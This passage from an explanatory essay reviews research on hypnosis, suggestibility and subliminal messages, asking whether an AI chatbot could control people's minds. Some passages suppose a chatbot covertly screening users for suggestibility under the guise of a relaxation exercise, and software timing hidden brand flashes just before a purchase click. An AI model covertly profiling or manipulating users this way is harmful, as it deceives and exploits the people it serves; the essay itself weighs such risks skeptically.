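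The hypnotized people kept tapping for an average of 10.7 minutes after the experimenter left. They opened their eyes after 16.5 minutes and first moved the stuck arm after 19.2, so they were evidently not just performing for her. But they also freed themselves, with difficulty, from a suggestion that was supposed to last until she lifted it. Most had a vague feeling that something was wrong, which gradually brought them out of hypnosis.

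Ordinary relaxation may account for some of the delay. In a 1941 study, a hypnotist abruptly left for an appointment, and 20 hypnotized people stayed in the room for about 28 minutes on average. A group of 25 people who were merely relaxing stayed for about 20 minutes, and the difference was not significant. Evans and Orne's experiment did not include a relaxation group.

### Reading without interference

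In the Stroop task, which is hard to fake, hypnotized people name the color in which a word is printed. If the word RED is printed in blue, people take longer to answer "blue" than they do for an unrelated word such as SHIP, because they can hardly help reading the word. Practice and financial rewards do little to reduce this interference.

Stroop interference is the delay in naming a word's ink color when the word spells a different color. In 2002 Amir Raz and his colleagues reported that highly hypnotizable people could reduce or eliminate it after a posthypnotic suggestion that the words would look meaningless. Barnier and colleagues noted that several other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect, but the evidence has since improved. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* (Palfi, Parris and colleagues, 2022) cites successful replications by independent laboratories and puts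 the typical reduction at about half. The suggestion also makes people faster on the conflicting words, so they aren't just slowing down on the easy ones. They probably still recognize the words as words. *Application of the ex-Gaussian function to the effect of the word blindness* analyzed response times, and the results pointed to "no word blindness".

If cold control theory is right, people should be able to get the same result deliberately. Without mentioning hypnosis, Palfi and colleagues asked students to try four strategies: looking away from the word, blurring their vision, focusing on a single letter, and reminding themselves of the task. Looking away and blurring greatly reduced interference in both experiments. But neither made people faster on the conflicting words, so hypnotized people are probably doing something else.

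This leaves cold control theory with an unsolved problem, and suggestion may give some people unusual control over their attention. But the result is poor evidence that suggestion can override a person's control, because the participants were trying to name the colors quickly and the suggestion helped them suppress a habit that slowed them.

### Pain and the brain

Suggestions can also change how much something hurts. In an experiment reported in *Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation*, pain ratings averaged 46 after neutral suggestions, 40 after suggestions of less pain and 56 after suggestions of more. The changes were larger in more suggestible people. Suggestibility had a correlation of 0.56 with pain relief and 0.68 with increased pain.

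Hypnosis gives patients modest pain relief. *A Systematic Review of Hypnosis for Clinical Pain Relief* (Yim and Derbyshire, 2026) pooled 57 randomized trials with 4,572 participants that compared hypnosis with inactive controls, such as a waiting list or usual care. Hypnosis reduced pain by 0.33 standard deviations, so the average hypnotized patient reported less pain than about 63% of the control patients. It was not clearly better than relaxation (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations in 14 trials), pain education or cognitive behavioral therapy. The review left out trials that had selected patients for high or low responsiveness to hypnosis, so the effect may be much larger in some people than the average.

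Much of the benefit of hypnosis for pain may come from time and attention. In *Adjunctive use of hypnosis for clinical pain*, adding hypnosis to usual care for chronic pain had no detectable effect when the control patients received similar time and attention. The estimated difference was 0.10 points on a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from −2.4 to 2.6. That interval excludes the average benefit reported in earlier reviews cited by Yim and Derbyshire, which was equivalent to roughly ten points.

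Brain imaging provides some evidence that suggestions change what people experience, not just what they report. In a study described by Lynn, Kirsch and colleagues, highly suggestible people looked at a gray pattern and, when told to, saw it in color. Activity in the left fusiform area, a region involved in seeing color, rose more than when they only imagined the color. The suggestion worked with or without an induction, although people reported being in a trance only after an induction. In another study, a region at the front of the brain was active when people heard a real sound or hallucinated one, but not when they imagined it.

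Imaging has been less helpful on the question of control. *Elucidating unconscious processing with instrumental hypnosis* describes a study in which people who felt less control over their movements had a weaker connection between an area that helps plan movements and the area that sends commands to the muscles. That result concerns only the feeling of lost control, and a scan can't show whether someone could have stopped. *Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability* reports that inductions mainly change activity in frontal and thalamic areas, and presents this as support for the view that higher mental functions direct hypnotic responses.

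Dienes and a colleague used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex that may support awareness of one's own intentions. People became more hypnotizable, and a preregistered replication found the same. Alcohol had a similar effect in another study. Lush and Dienes regard these results as support for cold control. But Woody and Bowers also hold that weaker frontal control makes people respond more to suggestion, so the results don't clearly favor either theory.

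### Changing experience and choosing acts

Hypnotic suggestion can dramatically change what people experience. Barnier told Cosmic Pancakes that some of her subjects held a cold metal ball, became convinced that it was heating up and threw it across the room. Others looked into a mirror and saw a stranger. A dishonest hypnotist might use such effects to deceive someone, as in Orne's example of the gun and the cigarette lighter. However, Orne argued that the altered perception is never complete. For example, someone who can't see a chair because of a suggestion will still walk around it.

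Barnier's volunteers had agreed to hypnosis and were trying to experience what she described. To make people act against their will, a suggestion would have to work even when they were seriously trying to resist it. There is little evidence that suggestions can do this, except with some simple movements. According to most of the theories, hypnotized people use their own ability to act but don't recognize that they are doing so. A more skillful hypnotist might therefore make the experience more convincing without gaining any power to make an unwilling person act.

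## Suggestibility as a stable trait

If hypnotized people produce the effects themselves, the result should depend more on who they are than on who hypnotizes them. Psychologists can check this because, since around 1960, they have given thousands of people the same suggestions and counted the responses.

### How the scales work

Researchers mostly use two tests, both published in 1962. In the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, Form C, a hypnotist tests one person at a time, reading from a script and scoring each response. In the Harvard Group Scale of Hypnotic Susceptibility, researchers can play a recording to a whole room, and people mark in a booklet what they did. Each test has twelve suggestions, worth one point each. For example, a person passes the suggestion that their hand is growing heavy if their outstretched hand sinks at least six inches.

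The Harvard scale consists mainly of movements. The recording tells people that their heads will fall forward, for example, or that they can't pull their interlocked fingers apart. Form C has more suggestions about perception and memory. Lichtenberg, Shapira and colleagues (2009), in *Israeli Norms for the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, Form C*, collected pass rates from several countries, including these four:

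| Suggestion | US (203 people) | Netherlands (135) | Israel, in Hebrew (169) | Mexico (513) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hand grows heavy and sinks | 92% | 87% | 90% | 96% |
| The hands move apart | 88% | 89% | 86% | 89% |
| A mosquito is buzzing | 48% | 34% | 51% | 73% |
| There is a taste in the mouth | 46% | 26% | 38% | 70% |
| An arm is too stiff to bend | 45% | 47% | 67% | 81% |
| A dream will come | 44% | 32% | 56% | 39% |
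| The person is a child again | 43% | 37% | 48% | 58% |
| An arm is too heavy to lift | 36% | 39% | 58% | 65% |
| Ammonia has no smell | 19% | 18% | 30% | 78% |
| A voice is speaking | 9% | 1% | 9% | 16% |
| An object in view is not there | 9% | 2% | 3% | 22% |
| Posthypnotic suggestion | 27% | 18% | 26% | 70% |
| Average score out of 12 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

Nearly everyone's hands move, but very few people hear a voice that isn't there. A high score shows that someone responds to many of the twelve suggestions, but these are all harmless and the person has agreed to try them, so the score doesn't show that they would obey a harmful one.

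Scores differ widely between countries, so they probably reflect more than a person's own suggestibility. Mexican participants were almost four times as likely as Dutch ones to respond to the posthypnotic suggestion. Translation, recruitment and local beliefs about hypnosis could all have contributed.

Pass-or-fail scoring is also crude. Acunzo and Terhune point out in *A critical review of standardized measures of hypnotic suggestibility* that the usual scales test each suggestion only once, so they can't show whether a person would respond again. In an older test that repeated a suggestion, people were supposed to feel compelled to say a certain word at each of seven cues. Of those tested, 64% never did, 11% did once, 13% did two to four times, and 12% did at least five times. High scorers also differ in which suggestions they respond to, so a hypnotist can't predict from someone's total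 score alone which suggestions will work on them.

### How many people score high

Zech, Riegel and colleagues (2024), in *HGSHS-5:G*, assembled the best large recent sample by pooling 15 studies that had used the full Harvard scale. They left out the amnesia item, which many of the studies had recorded inconsistently, and scored 1,963 people on the other 11 items. About 12% scored low (0–3), 57% medium (4–7) and 31% high (8–11).

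The share of high scorers ranged from 17% to 48% across studies that used the same test. It also depends on the cutoff score researchers choose. Bai (2024), in *Scientists use high-tech brain stimulation to make people more hypnotizable*, puts the share of highly hypnotizable adults at 15%, counting only those who score 9 or 10 on a ten-point measure.

Most of the people in the pooled studies were students, often psychology students earning course credit. Zech and colleagues also looked at six studies that used a short version of the scale, with five challenges such as trying to bend a stiff arm. Among 276 surgical patients, 42% failed all five. Only 7% of a group of sports students scored high (4 or 5), compared with 56% of people attending a hypnosis meeting, so people who seek out hypnosis are evidently not representative of everyone else.

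Researchers can also measure suggestibility without mentioning hypnosis. Schiltenwolf, Schreiter and Lush (2026), in *Norms for a German version of the Phenomenological Control Scale*, played recorded suggestions over the internet to 299 people, who rated how strongly they experienced each one from 0 to 5. The average rating was 3.6 for a heavy hand, 0.6 for hearing "Happy Birthday" and 0.3 for failing to see one of three colored balls. Overall scores roughly followed a bell curve, with no obvious gap between suggestible people and everyone else, so any figure for the size of the susceptible minority depends partly on where researchers set the cutoff.

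### Stability over decades

In 1974 Morgan, Johnson and Hilgard reported a correlation of 0.60 between the hypnotizability scores of 85 people tested twice, about ten years apart. (A correlation of 1 would mean that people's relative positions had not changed, and 0 would mean that the first score was useless for predicting the second.) In *On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period*, Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo (1989) reported on 50 people who took a twelve-item Stanford test as students between 1958 and 1962, and again in 1970 and 1985. The correlation was 0.64 over roughly the first ten years, 0.82 over the next fifteen and 0.71 over the whole period. Half the people changed by no more than one point. According to Bai, hypnotizability is about as stable as IQ.

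Even with a correlation of 0.71, individual scores can change a lot. Suppose a student scores two standard deviations above average, which is higher than about 98% of people. The best prediction for 25 years later is 0.71 × 2 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations above average, or higher than about 92%. If scores follow a normal distribution, the student has only about a one in five chance of still being at least two standard deviations above average. Part of the expected drop comes from measurement error, because extreme scores are often partly due to luck that is unlikely to repeat. The sample was also small, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.83.

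Tests a few weeks apart can agree less well than tests 25 years apart. In *The influence of experience and modality of presentation* (Rasch and Cordi, 2024), 102 students took the Harvard scale once online and once in a classroom, one to six weeks apart, and their two scores correlated at only 0.44. Another 77 students took it twice in person, two weeks apart. Those who had scored at least 7 the first time fell from an average of 8.1 to 6.0, while the others barely changed. If chance were the only cause of the drop, the low scorers should have risen, so something else, perhaps boredom, probably lowered scores generally. People also score themselves on the Harvard scale, whereas a hypnotist scored the test in the 25-year study.

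Even a perfect correlation wouldn't prove that hypnotizability can't be changed. If a course added three points to everyone's score, people would keep the same relative positions and the correlation would still be 1. The long-term studies show what happens to hypnotizability over an ordinary life, not how much a determined attempt could raise it. According to Hypnosis and Suggestion's *How is hypnosis measured?*, some researchers argue that hypnotizability is stable only until someone tries to change it.

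### How much the hypnotist matters

In 1961 Weitzenhoffer and Sjoberg gave people 17 suggestions with and without an induction. Kihlstrom discusses their data in Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview (Part 2)*. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.79, so people who responded well after an induction had mostly responded well without one. But the induction raised scores, by 0.80 standard deviations in Kihlstrom's calculation. He gets smaller effects, 0.42 or 0.64 depending on the method, from an experiment by Hilgard and Tart that compared hypnosis with instructions to use one's imagination.

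In some settings, mentioning hypnosis may even make people less responsive to suggestions. *The Japanese version of the Phenomenological Control Scale* compares earlier results for two similar sets of suggestions. People given one set as a test of imagination averaged 1.93 out of 5, while a separate group given the other as hypnosis averaged 1.36. The groups may have differed in other ways, and other studies have found the opposite, but some people probably resist anything called hypnosis.

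Kihlstrom also retells a story about the psychologist George Estabrooks, who recorded a hypnotic induction in the 1920s so that all his subjects would hear the same thing. One day he put on the record, left the room and returned to find his subject deeply hypnotized. He later realized that he had played a record of a Swiss yodeler. Kihlstrom heard the story from Orne, and it may have been embellished, but it illustrates how a willing and experienced subject can become hypnotized without hearing an induction.

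More systematic evidence suggests that the choice of hypnotist makes little difference. Lichtenberg and colleagues used three hypnotists, and the people they tested averaged 5.8, 5.3 and 5.7 points, a difference that chance could easily produce. *Effects of Sex and Degree of Personal Contact on Hypnotic Susceptibility* (DeVoge, Johnson and colleagues, 1977) found that the hypnotist's sex had no significant effect on the scores of 77 people. More personal contact seemed to help slightly, but the researchers thought this needed replication. Rasch and Cordi found no difference between hearing the recording at home over a video call and in a classroom. They also describe an earlier experiment, *Can hypnotic suggestibility be measured online?*, in which students responded about as well alone at home as with an experimenter present.

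These results undermine one of the skeptics' arguments about the channel. If a recording works about as well as a live hypnotist, a machine's lack of a body or commanding presence matters little, at least for suggestions like these.

These studies are weaker evidence about the hypnotist's skill. The hypnotists all followed a script, so none of them could choose different words for each listener, watch the response and try again. People who blame the hypnotists for past failures expect an AI to be better at this. The studies show that voice and manner add little when the words are fixed, but they can't show how much effect better words would have.

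### Training and brain stimulation

The best-known attempt to raise hypnotizability is the Carleton Skills Training Program, which Nicholas Spanos, Donald Gorassini and their colleagues developed in the 1980s. It gives people information about hypnosis, teaches them strategies for following suggestions and shows them someone responding well. According to Rasch and Cordi, the original researchers found that the program increased both people's visible responses to suggestions and the experiences they reported. Other researchers confirmed the gains two and three weeks later, but one team found an improvement only in visible responses.

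If trained people do more but don't experience more, they may have learned only what a good subject is supposed to do. Kihlstrom told Cosmic Pancakes that the program was "thoroughly laced with compliance". The program's defenders can reply that learning to respond is a real change even if it begins with deliberate effort. The dispute makes little difference to someone hoping to hack minds, because the training requires the trainee's cooperation.

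Practice alone doesn't seem to make people more suggestible. Rasch and Cordi tested 77 students twice. Between the tests, one group was supposed to listen to a recorded hypnosis session every day, a second to practice muscle relaxation and a third to do nothing special. The three groups' scores changed by similar amounts.

Lowering responsiveness may be much easier. In a 1964 experiment that Kihlstrom describes, Theodore Barber and David Calverley tested student nurses on a suggestibility scale. A supervisor then told some of them that the hospital's doctors considered them too gullible and that their responses had shown this. When they took the test again, their scores fell almost to zero. Barber told another group that the experiment would be worthless unless they tried, and their scores rose. Kihlstrom thinks that much of this was ordinary social compliance, and the nurses may well have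 held back on purpose. If so, a short lecture gave them a reason to resist, and they apparently had little difficulty doing so.

Stimulating the brain directly can raise hypnotizability a little. Afik Faerman and his colleagues tested this in a Stanford trial, described by Bai, of 80 patients with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. None of the patients was highly hypnotizable. The researchers used brain scans to find the right spot on the left side of each patient's prefrontal cortex. Half the patients then received 92 seconds of magnetic pulses there, and the other half received a sham treatment that looked and felt the same. Neither the patients nor the clinicians who tested them knew who had received the real treatment. It raised hypnotizability scores by about one point out of ten, but an hour later the groups no longer differed significantly.

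The difference between the groups was only just significant even at first (p = 0.046), so the result needs replication. A study using a different technique offers some support. In *Alteration of hypnotic experience following transcranial electrical stimulation* (2022), Perri and Di Filippo applied a weak electric current to the same region in 33 people and reported that it raised hypnotizability by 15.4%. In *Transcranial electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex to boost the hypnosis experience* (2023), they found that people who had responded least beforehand gained the most, though low scorers also tend to improve on a second test by chance.

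These experiments show that hypnotizability isn't completely fixed. But a machine that can only send words, sounds and images can't deliver magnetic pulses, and neither technique has permanently turned unresponsive people into excellent subjects.

### Other kinds of suggestibility

Suggestibility scales measure something narrower than gullibility, and other tests exist for other kinds of influence. The nurses' supervisor treated responding to suggestions as a sign of gullibility, but Schiltenwolf and colleagues call it a myth that people who respond are unusually socially compliant.

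The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson studied how people give in to questioning. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate* describes his scale, which first counts how often a person accepts false information in leading questions. The interviewer then criticizes the person's answers and repeats the questions to see how many answers change under pressure. People are most vulnerable when they are unsure of their memory, trust the interviewer and think they are expected to know the answer. Leading questions can also distort what people later remember.

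Gudjonsson distinguishes this kind of suggestibility from compliance. A suggestible witness comes to accept what the questioner says, whereas a compliant one goes along with it for some immediate benefit, typically to please someone or avoid a confrontation (*The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* discusses both). A compliant person may confess to a crime while knowing they didn't commit it. Neither tendency requires the ability to hallucinate a suggested sound, such as a mosquito.

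There is little evidence on how strongly these tendencies go together. Kihlstrom told Cosmic Pancakes that there are many kinds of suggestibility and that hypnotizability is not related to all of them. He complained that people talk about measuring the relationships but nobody does it. *Italian adaptation of the Multidimensional Iowa Suggestibility Scale (MISS)* reports that statistical studies have found no common structure, so researchers still disagree about whether suggestibility is one trait or several.

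Studies of hypnotizability and social influence have had mixed results. In 1964 Moore found no relationship between hypnotizability and a measure of how easily other people influenced someone. In 1981 Graham and Greene found a connection between hypnotizability and giving money to one's old college, but they couldn't show that suggestibility outside hypnosis explained the gifts. A weak correlation might understate the true relationship, because unreliable tests make correlations look smaller. If two traits have a true correlation of 0.4 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of only about 0.2.

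Hypnotizability seems to overlap only partly with placebo responses, in which people improve because they expect a treatment to work. *Hypnotic suggestibility as a moderator of treatment response* cites research linking higher suggestibility to early changes in symptoms and reports of side effects among people taking antidepressants, presumably because of their expectations. But Kihlstrom cites a 1969 experiment from Orne's laboratory, which Irving Kirsch later replicated, as evidence that hypnotic pain relief involves more than a placebo effect.

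People who respond poorly to hypnosis can still be very obedient. Orne and Evans's simulators, who were chosen because they responded poorly, attempted every dangerous task, and Milgram did not select the participants in his obedience experiments for hypnotizability. A low hypnotizability score therefore does not protect someone from an authority with a good cover story.

If these kinds of susceptibility are mostly separate, a machine that combined many persuaders' methods could reach more people than any single method would. But this is useful only if the methods achieve the same thing. One person might feel that their arm is stiff, another might accept a false detail about a robbery, and a third might feel better after taking a sugar pill. Producing all three effects would not get all three people to carry out an act of the persuader's choosing.

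### A small share of a billion people

A small susceptible minority can still be a lot of people. If a chatbot has a billion users and 15% of them are highly hypnotizable, that is 150 million people. If 3% could be made not to see an object in front of them, as in the Israeli sample, that is 30 million people, and even one user in 100,000 is 10,000 people.

Highly suggestible people might be easy to find. Participants in Schiltenwolf and colleagues' study typically finished the whole test at home in about 16 minutes. A chatbot could present a similar test as a relaxation exercise and record who responded.

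But only some of these highly hypnotizable users, if any, could be controlled. Suppose, using invented fractions, that a tenth of the 150 million would go along with hypnotic suggestions from a chatbot, and that a tenth of those would respond to the particular suggestion the persuader needed. That leaves 1.5 million people. The main uncertainty is how many of them would respond to a suggestion to do something they firmly opposed. If one in a thousand would, the persuader controls 1,500 people, but if none would, the persuader controls nobody, no matter how many users the chatbot has.

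The scales can't measure that last fraction, because they contain only harmless suggestions and the people taking them are free to stop responding. An ordinary experiment couldn't show that it is zero either. If researchers tried to override 300 highly hypnotizable people and failed every time, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), which would be 1.5 million people out of 150 million.

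## Subliminal messages

People can refuse a suggestion in a hypnotizability test, but not a message they haven't noticed. Strong effects from subliminal messages would therefore undermine the skeptics' main argument.

### The popcorn experiment

On September 12, 1957, the market researcher James Vicary held a press conference in New York to announce a new kind of advertising. He said that for six weeks, a device in a New Jersey movie theater had flashed messages onto the screen every five seconds, telling the audience to eat popcorn and drink Coca-Cola. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Fairleigh Dickinson University, reported an audience of 45,699 people and sales increases of 57.7% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coca-Cola. Each flash supposedly lasted 1/3000 of a second, so in a two-hour film the words would have been on the screen for about half a second in total.

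The announcement caused alarm. The editor Norman Cousins asked why a device that could sell popcorn couldn't also sell politicians, and Aldous Huxley imagined dictators installing subliminal projectors in schools and hospitals. According to Vokey's *Subliminal Messages*, Britain and Australia banned the technique, and the US National Association of Broadcasters forbade its members to use it. The Federal Communications Commission warned that stations could lose their licenses but left the matter to another agency.

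Vicary never published the study. When he demonstrated the machine to critics, it often didn't work, and when it did, nobody in the audience felt any urge to obey. An independent company ran a controlled test and found no increase in sales. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Call now" 352 times during a popular Sunday-night program, and the number of phone calls did not rise. About 500 viewers wrote in to guess the message, and none guessed correctly. Nearly half said the program had made them hungry or thirsty. They had probably heard about Vicary's popcorn study, so the rumor of a hidden message seems to have affected them more than the message did.

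In 1962 Vicary admitted to Advertising Age that his company had done no research beyond what it needed for a patent, and that his data were "too small to be meaningful". Vokey concludes that the experiment never happened. Vicary's words are consistent with a tiny trial, but the famous sales figures are worthless as evidence either way. The hoax had still convinced many people. By the 1980s, over 80% of Americans knew of subliminal advertising, and about 70% of those thought it increased sales.

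Because Vicary's study was fraudulent, it provided no evidence about whether hidden messages work. Other researchers had to test the idea properly.

### Self-help tapes with the wrong labels

By the early 1990s, Americans were spending about $50 million a year on tapes that supposedly hid helpful messages under music. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues tested some of these tapes in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991). They recruited 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem, and had them use a tape for a month as the manufacturer recommended. Some of the tapes labeled "memory" were actually self-esteem tapes, and vice versa. Neither the participants nor the experimenters who dealt with them knew which tapes were mislabeled.

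Swapping the labels separated the effect of the hidden words from the effect of believing in them. The hidden words had no detectable effect on memory or self-esteem. Everyone's scores improved somewhat on both measures, which the researchers attributed to a general placebo effect, though practice at the tests may also have helped. More than a third of the participants believed they had improved in the area named on the label, whatever was on the tape. Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results study says* describes a study in which volunteers with "self-esteem" tapes were almost three times as likely as those with "memory" tapes to report higher self-esteem, although the tapes changed none of 14 test scores.

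This explains why customers' satisfaction is poor evidence that the products work. The result is also strong evidence against the products, although a comparison of two groups of about 118 people could easily miss an effect smaller than a third of a standard deviation. It is weaker evidence against subliminal messages in general, because the tapes may have been too quiet for the ear to detect. When the psychologist Philip Merikle analyzed a collection of commercial tapes with sensitive equipment, he found only music.

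### Hidden advertisements

*A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) pooled 23 results from nine articles. In these experiments, people were exposed to a hidden brand name or image, then chose between products or advertisements, or said what they would buy. The combined effect was practically zero, at 0.0045 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.07).

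The results varied more than chance would explain, so Trappey removed two outliers, both from the same study, and recalculated the effect. It rose to 0.12 standard deviations, equivalent to raising the share of people who choose a product from 47% to 53%, which would be valuable to an advertiser. But both outliers were negative, and he kept positive results that were even further from zero, so the second estimate is probably too high. He also seems to have counted many people several times, which would make his confidence intervals too narrow. Four results list 425 participants each and ten list 106 each, apparently because the same people judged several products.

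### Backward messages

In the early 1980s, preachers in the United States and Canada claimed that rock bands, or Satan, had hidden evil messages in songs by recording the messages backward. They said listeners unconsciously understood these messages when the record played forward. Arkansas legislators passed a bill requiring warning labels on such records.

Vokey and his colleague Don Read tested the claim on 65 students, using ordinary sentences that they had recorded and reversed. In an article also called *Subliminal Messages* (1985), Vokey and Read reported how well the students could judge various features of the reversed speech:

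| What the students judged | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the speaker was a man or a woman | 98.9% | 50% |
| Whether two passages had the same male speaker | 78.5% | 50% |
| Whether the language was English, French or German | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Whether a given word had been in the sentence | 55.8% | 50% |
| Whether the sentence was a question or a statement | 52.1% | 50% |
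| Whether the sentence made sense | 45.2% | 50% |
| Whether two sentences meant the same | 44.8% | 50% |
| Whether it was a nursery rhyme, Christian, satanic, pornographic or an advertisement | 19.4% | 20% |

The students could tell a lot about the sound of the speech but almost nothing about its meaning. On two of the tasks, they did slightly but significantly worse than chance, possibly because they judged by sound. The sentences with the same meaning were worded differently, one active and one passive, so they would have sounded different when reversed.

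Vokey and Read also looked for unconscious influence on behavior. They played reversed sentences such as "A saxophone is a reed instrument" and then asked the students to spell a list of words that included "reed". Earlier research had found that hearing such a sentence forward makes people more likely to write "reed" than "read", even if they don't remember hearing the word. The reversed sentences had no such effect.

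People hear phrases in reversed speech once someone tells them what to listen for. Vokey and Read found that a reversed reading of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" seemed to contain "I saw Satan". Most students heard the phrases the researchers suggested, but about four-fifths of those who heard one phrase had not noticed it when the passage played earlier. The preachers also told audiences what they were about to hear. After an Arkansas newspaper put the research on its front page, the labeling bill went back to the state senate, which rejected it.

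In December 1985, two young men in Nevada attempted suicide after drinking, smoking marijuana and listening to a Judas Priest album. One died and the other survived with severe injuries. Their families sued the band and CBS Records, blaming several backward messages and a faint "Do it" that supposedly played forward in one song. The case came to trial in Reno in 1990.

Vokey and Read were expert witnesses for the defense. According to Vokey, the judge ruled that subliminal messages lack the constitutional protection of other speech, because listeners can't reject a message they don't know they are hearing. The judge still decided for the band, because the families hadn't proved that anyone had put the words there on purpose. The verdict is therefore little help in deciding whether the words could have had any effect. Even if both men registered "Do it" unconsciously, the phrase doesn't specify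 what to do. The survivor first gave the police a different explanation, that "life sucks".

### How masked priming works

Some messages affect people who don't notice them. The most reliable evidence comes from masked priming, in which a word or picture (the prime) appears very briefly, followed by a meaningless pattern (the mask) that disrupts conscious perception of it. The person then responds to something clearly visible (the target). If they respond faster when the prime and target are related, the prime must have had some effect.

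*Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* (Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical experiment. A pattern of random dots appeared for 67 milliseconds, then a familiar logo for 17, a blank screen for 50 and more dots for 67. A string of letters followed, and participants pressed one key if it was a word and another if it wasn't. After a McDonald's logo, for example, they might see MCDONALD'S, HAMBURGER or an unrelated word.

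A third of a second after the logo appeared, people recognized the matching brand name 55 milliseconds faster than an unrelated one. The advantage fell to 39 milliseconds after one second and 26 after five. For associated words such as HAMBURGER, it was 21 milliseconds at first and no longer significant after one second. The logos in this experiment were at the edge of visibility, so some participants may have glimpsed them, but the researchers also reported effects lasting over five seconds when participants weren't conscious of the logos. The researchers kept reusing the same five logos and 20 words, which may have helped the effect last.

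Five seconds is unusually long, since most studies find such effects vanish within a few hundred milliseconds. According to the University of Washington's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996), Greenwald called unconscious cognition "a pretty dumb but fast processor" and got consistent results only when the target followed within a tenth of a second and people had to answer quickly.

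Other experiments measured preferences and behavior rather than reaction times. *What Every Skeptic Should Know About Subliminal Persuasion* (Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski, 1999) describes one in which people saw irregular polygons five times each, for a millisecond at a time. They could only guess which of two shapes they had seen before, but when asked which they liked better, they chose the familiar one 60% of the time. In another, Steven Neuberg flashed words such as "hostile" and "cutthroat" before a game in which players could cooperate or compete. The words made people who already tended to compete more competitive, but had no effect on those who tended to cooperate.

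### Checking that nobody saw the message

These results are interesting only if people didn't see the primes, which is hard to establish. Vokey distinguishes a subjective threshold, below which people say they are only guessing, from a lower objective threshold, below which their guesses are no better than chance. In 1884 Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow found a gap between the two when they compared slightly different pressures on their own fingertips. They felt sure they were guessing, but they were right more often than chance would predict.

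Vokey sees no good evidence that anything below the objective threshold affects people. Effects between the objective and subjective thresholds are real, but a cautious person may say "I'm guessing" after partly seeing the word. Muscarella and colleagues criticize studies of subliminal advertising for relying on what people report or on whether they can name the prime, because both methods can miss partial awareness.

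A stricter check is to tell people about the primes afterward and have them guess what each one was. In Muscarella and colleagues' version, participants had 40 attempts to say whether a logo or some other picture had appeared. This check can still miss awareness in individuals, because one person needs at least 27 correct answers out of 40 to differ significantly from chance (at the 5% level, two-sided). Someone whose true accuracy was 60% would score below 27 in about four tests out of five, and would look unaware. Averaging over a group makes the test more sensitive, but a few people who saw the primes clearly could still produce much of an apparently unconscious effect.

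### Thirsty people and iced tea

In 2006 Karremans, Stroebe and Claus tested a claim close to Vicary's. During a visual detection task, they flashed the brand name "Lipton Ice" 25 times to some people and the meaningless string "Npeic Tol" to others. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and a brand of mineral water. Those shown the brand name chose Lipton Ice more often, but only if they were thirsty.

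Several other experiments had similar results. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) flashed smiling or frowning faces and then let people pour themselves a drink. Thirsty people poured and drank more after smiles and less after frowns, though they reported no change in how they felt.

The Psychologist describes a study in which Thijs Verwijmeren and his colleagues flashed the name of a soft drink at students for 17 milliseconds, after warning half of them that they would receive a subliminal message that could affect their behavior. The warning protected the thirsty students from the message's influence. This result is a problem for the judge's reasoning in the Judas Priest case. People can't reject a word they don't see, but if the word makes a drink more appealing, they can still notice that they want the drink and reconsider.

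### Failed replications

The evidence for effects on choices has weakened. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* reports two attempts to reproduce the thirst effect. The first, with 230 people, produced some hints that a hidden brand name affected decisions about drinks. In the second, the researchers made 146 people as thirsty as possible, and the brand name had no effect on their choices.

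Researchers have also failed to reproduce subliminal anchoring, in which a number people don't consciously see supposedly shifts their estimates toward it. In *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, Röseler, Schütz and colleagues report two large preregistered replications, neither of which found the effect.

The problem extends to visible words. In a 1996 experiment, John Bargh and colleagues had students work on sentences containing words about old age, and reported that the students then walked more slowly to the elevator. Epley and colleagues relied partly on this study to argue that unconscious processes affect behavior. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reviews the later evidence and concludes that preregistered studies have largely failed to reproduce such effects, and that most researchers in the field have abandoned them. Hidden words about old age are unlikely to slow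 people down if visible ones don't.

Publication bias explains much of the earlier optimism. Replication Index argues that social psychologists used experiments to collect support for effects rather than to test whether the effects existed, and hid the studies that failed. When researchers run many small experiments and publish only the successes, even an effect that doesn't exist will seem to have been independently confirmed several times. The finding that people must be thirsty may describe a real effect, or thirst may be the condition in which the first researchers happened to get a significant result.

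The evidence for masked priming of reaction times is stronger than the evidence for subliminal effects on choices. Each person in a priming experiment responds to hundreds of targets, while a study of drink choices may get only one answer from each participant. The priming effect also appears in many laboratories. The best-supported effects are therefore also the least useful for persuasion, because a persuader gains nothing when someone recognizes a word a twentieth of a second sooner.

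### What better design could change

A more intelligent sender still couldn't get a message past the objective threshold, because the limit there is in the recipient's senses. Just above that threshold, a message can affect people without their noticing it, but the range is narrow and shifts with attention, lighting and distance from the screen. Epley and colleagues point out that laboratories controlled all of these carefully. A movie theater can't adjust a flash for each person in the audience, but a headset that tracked its wearer's eyes might be able to. The failures in cinemas and on television are therefore poor evidence about whether a message tailored to one viewer would work.

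The rapid fading might also matter less when software controls the screen. An advertiser in 1957 needed the effect to last until the intermission, but software could flash a brand name just before someone clicks "buy".

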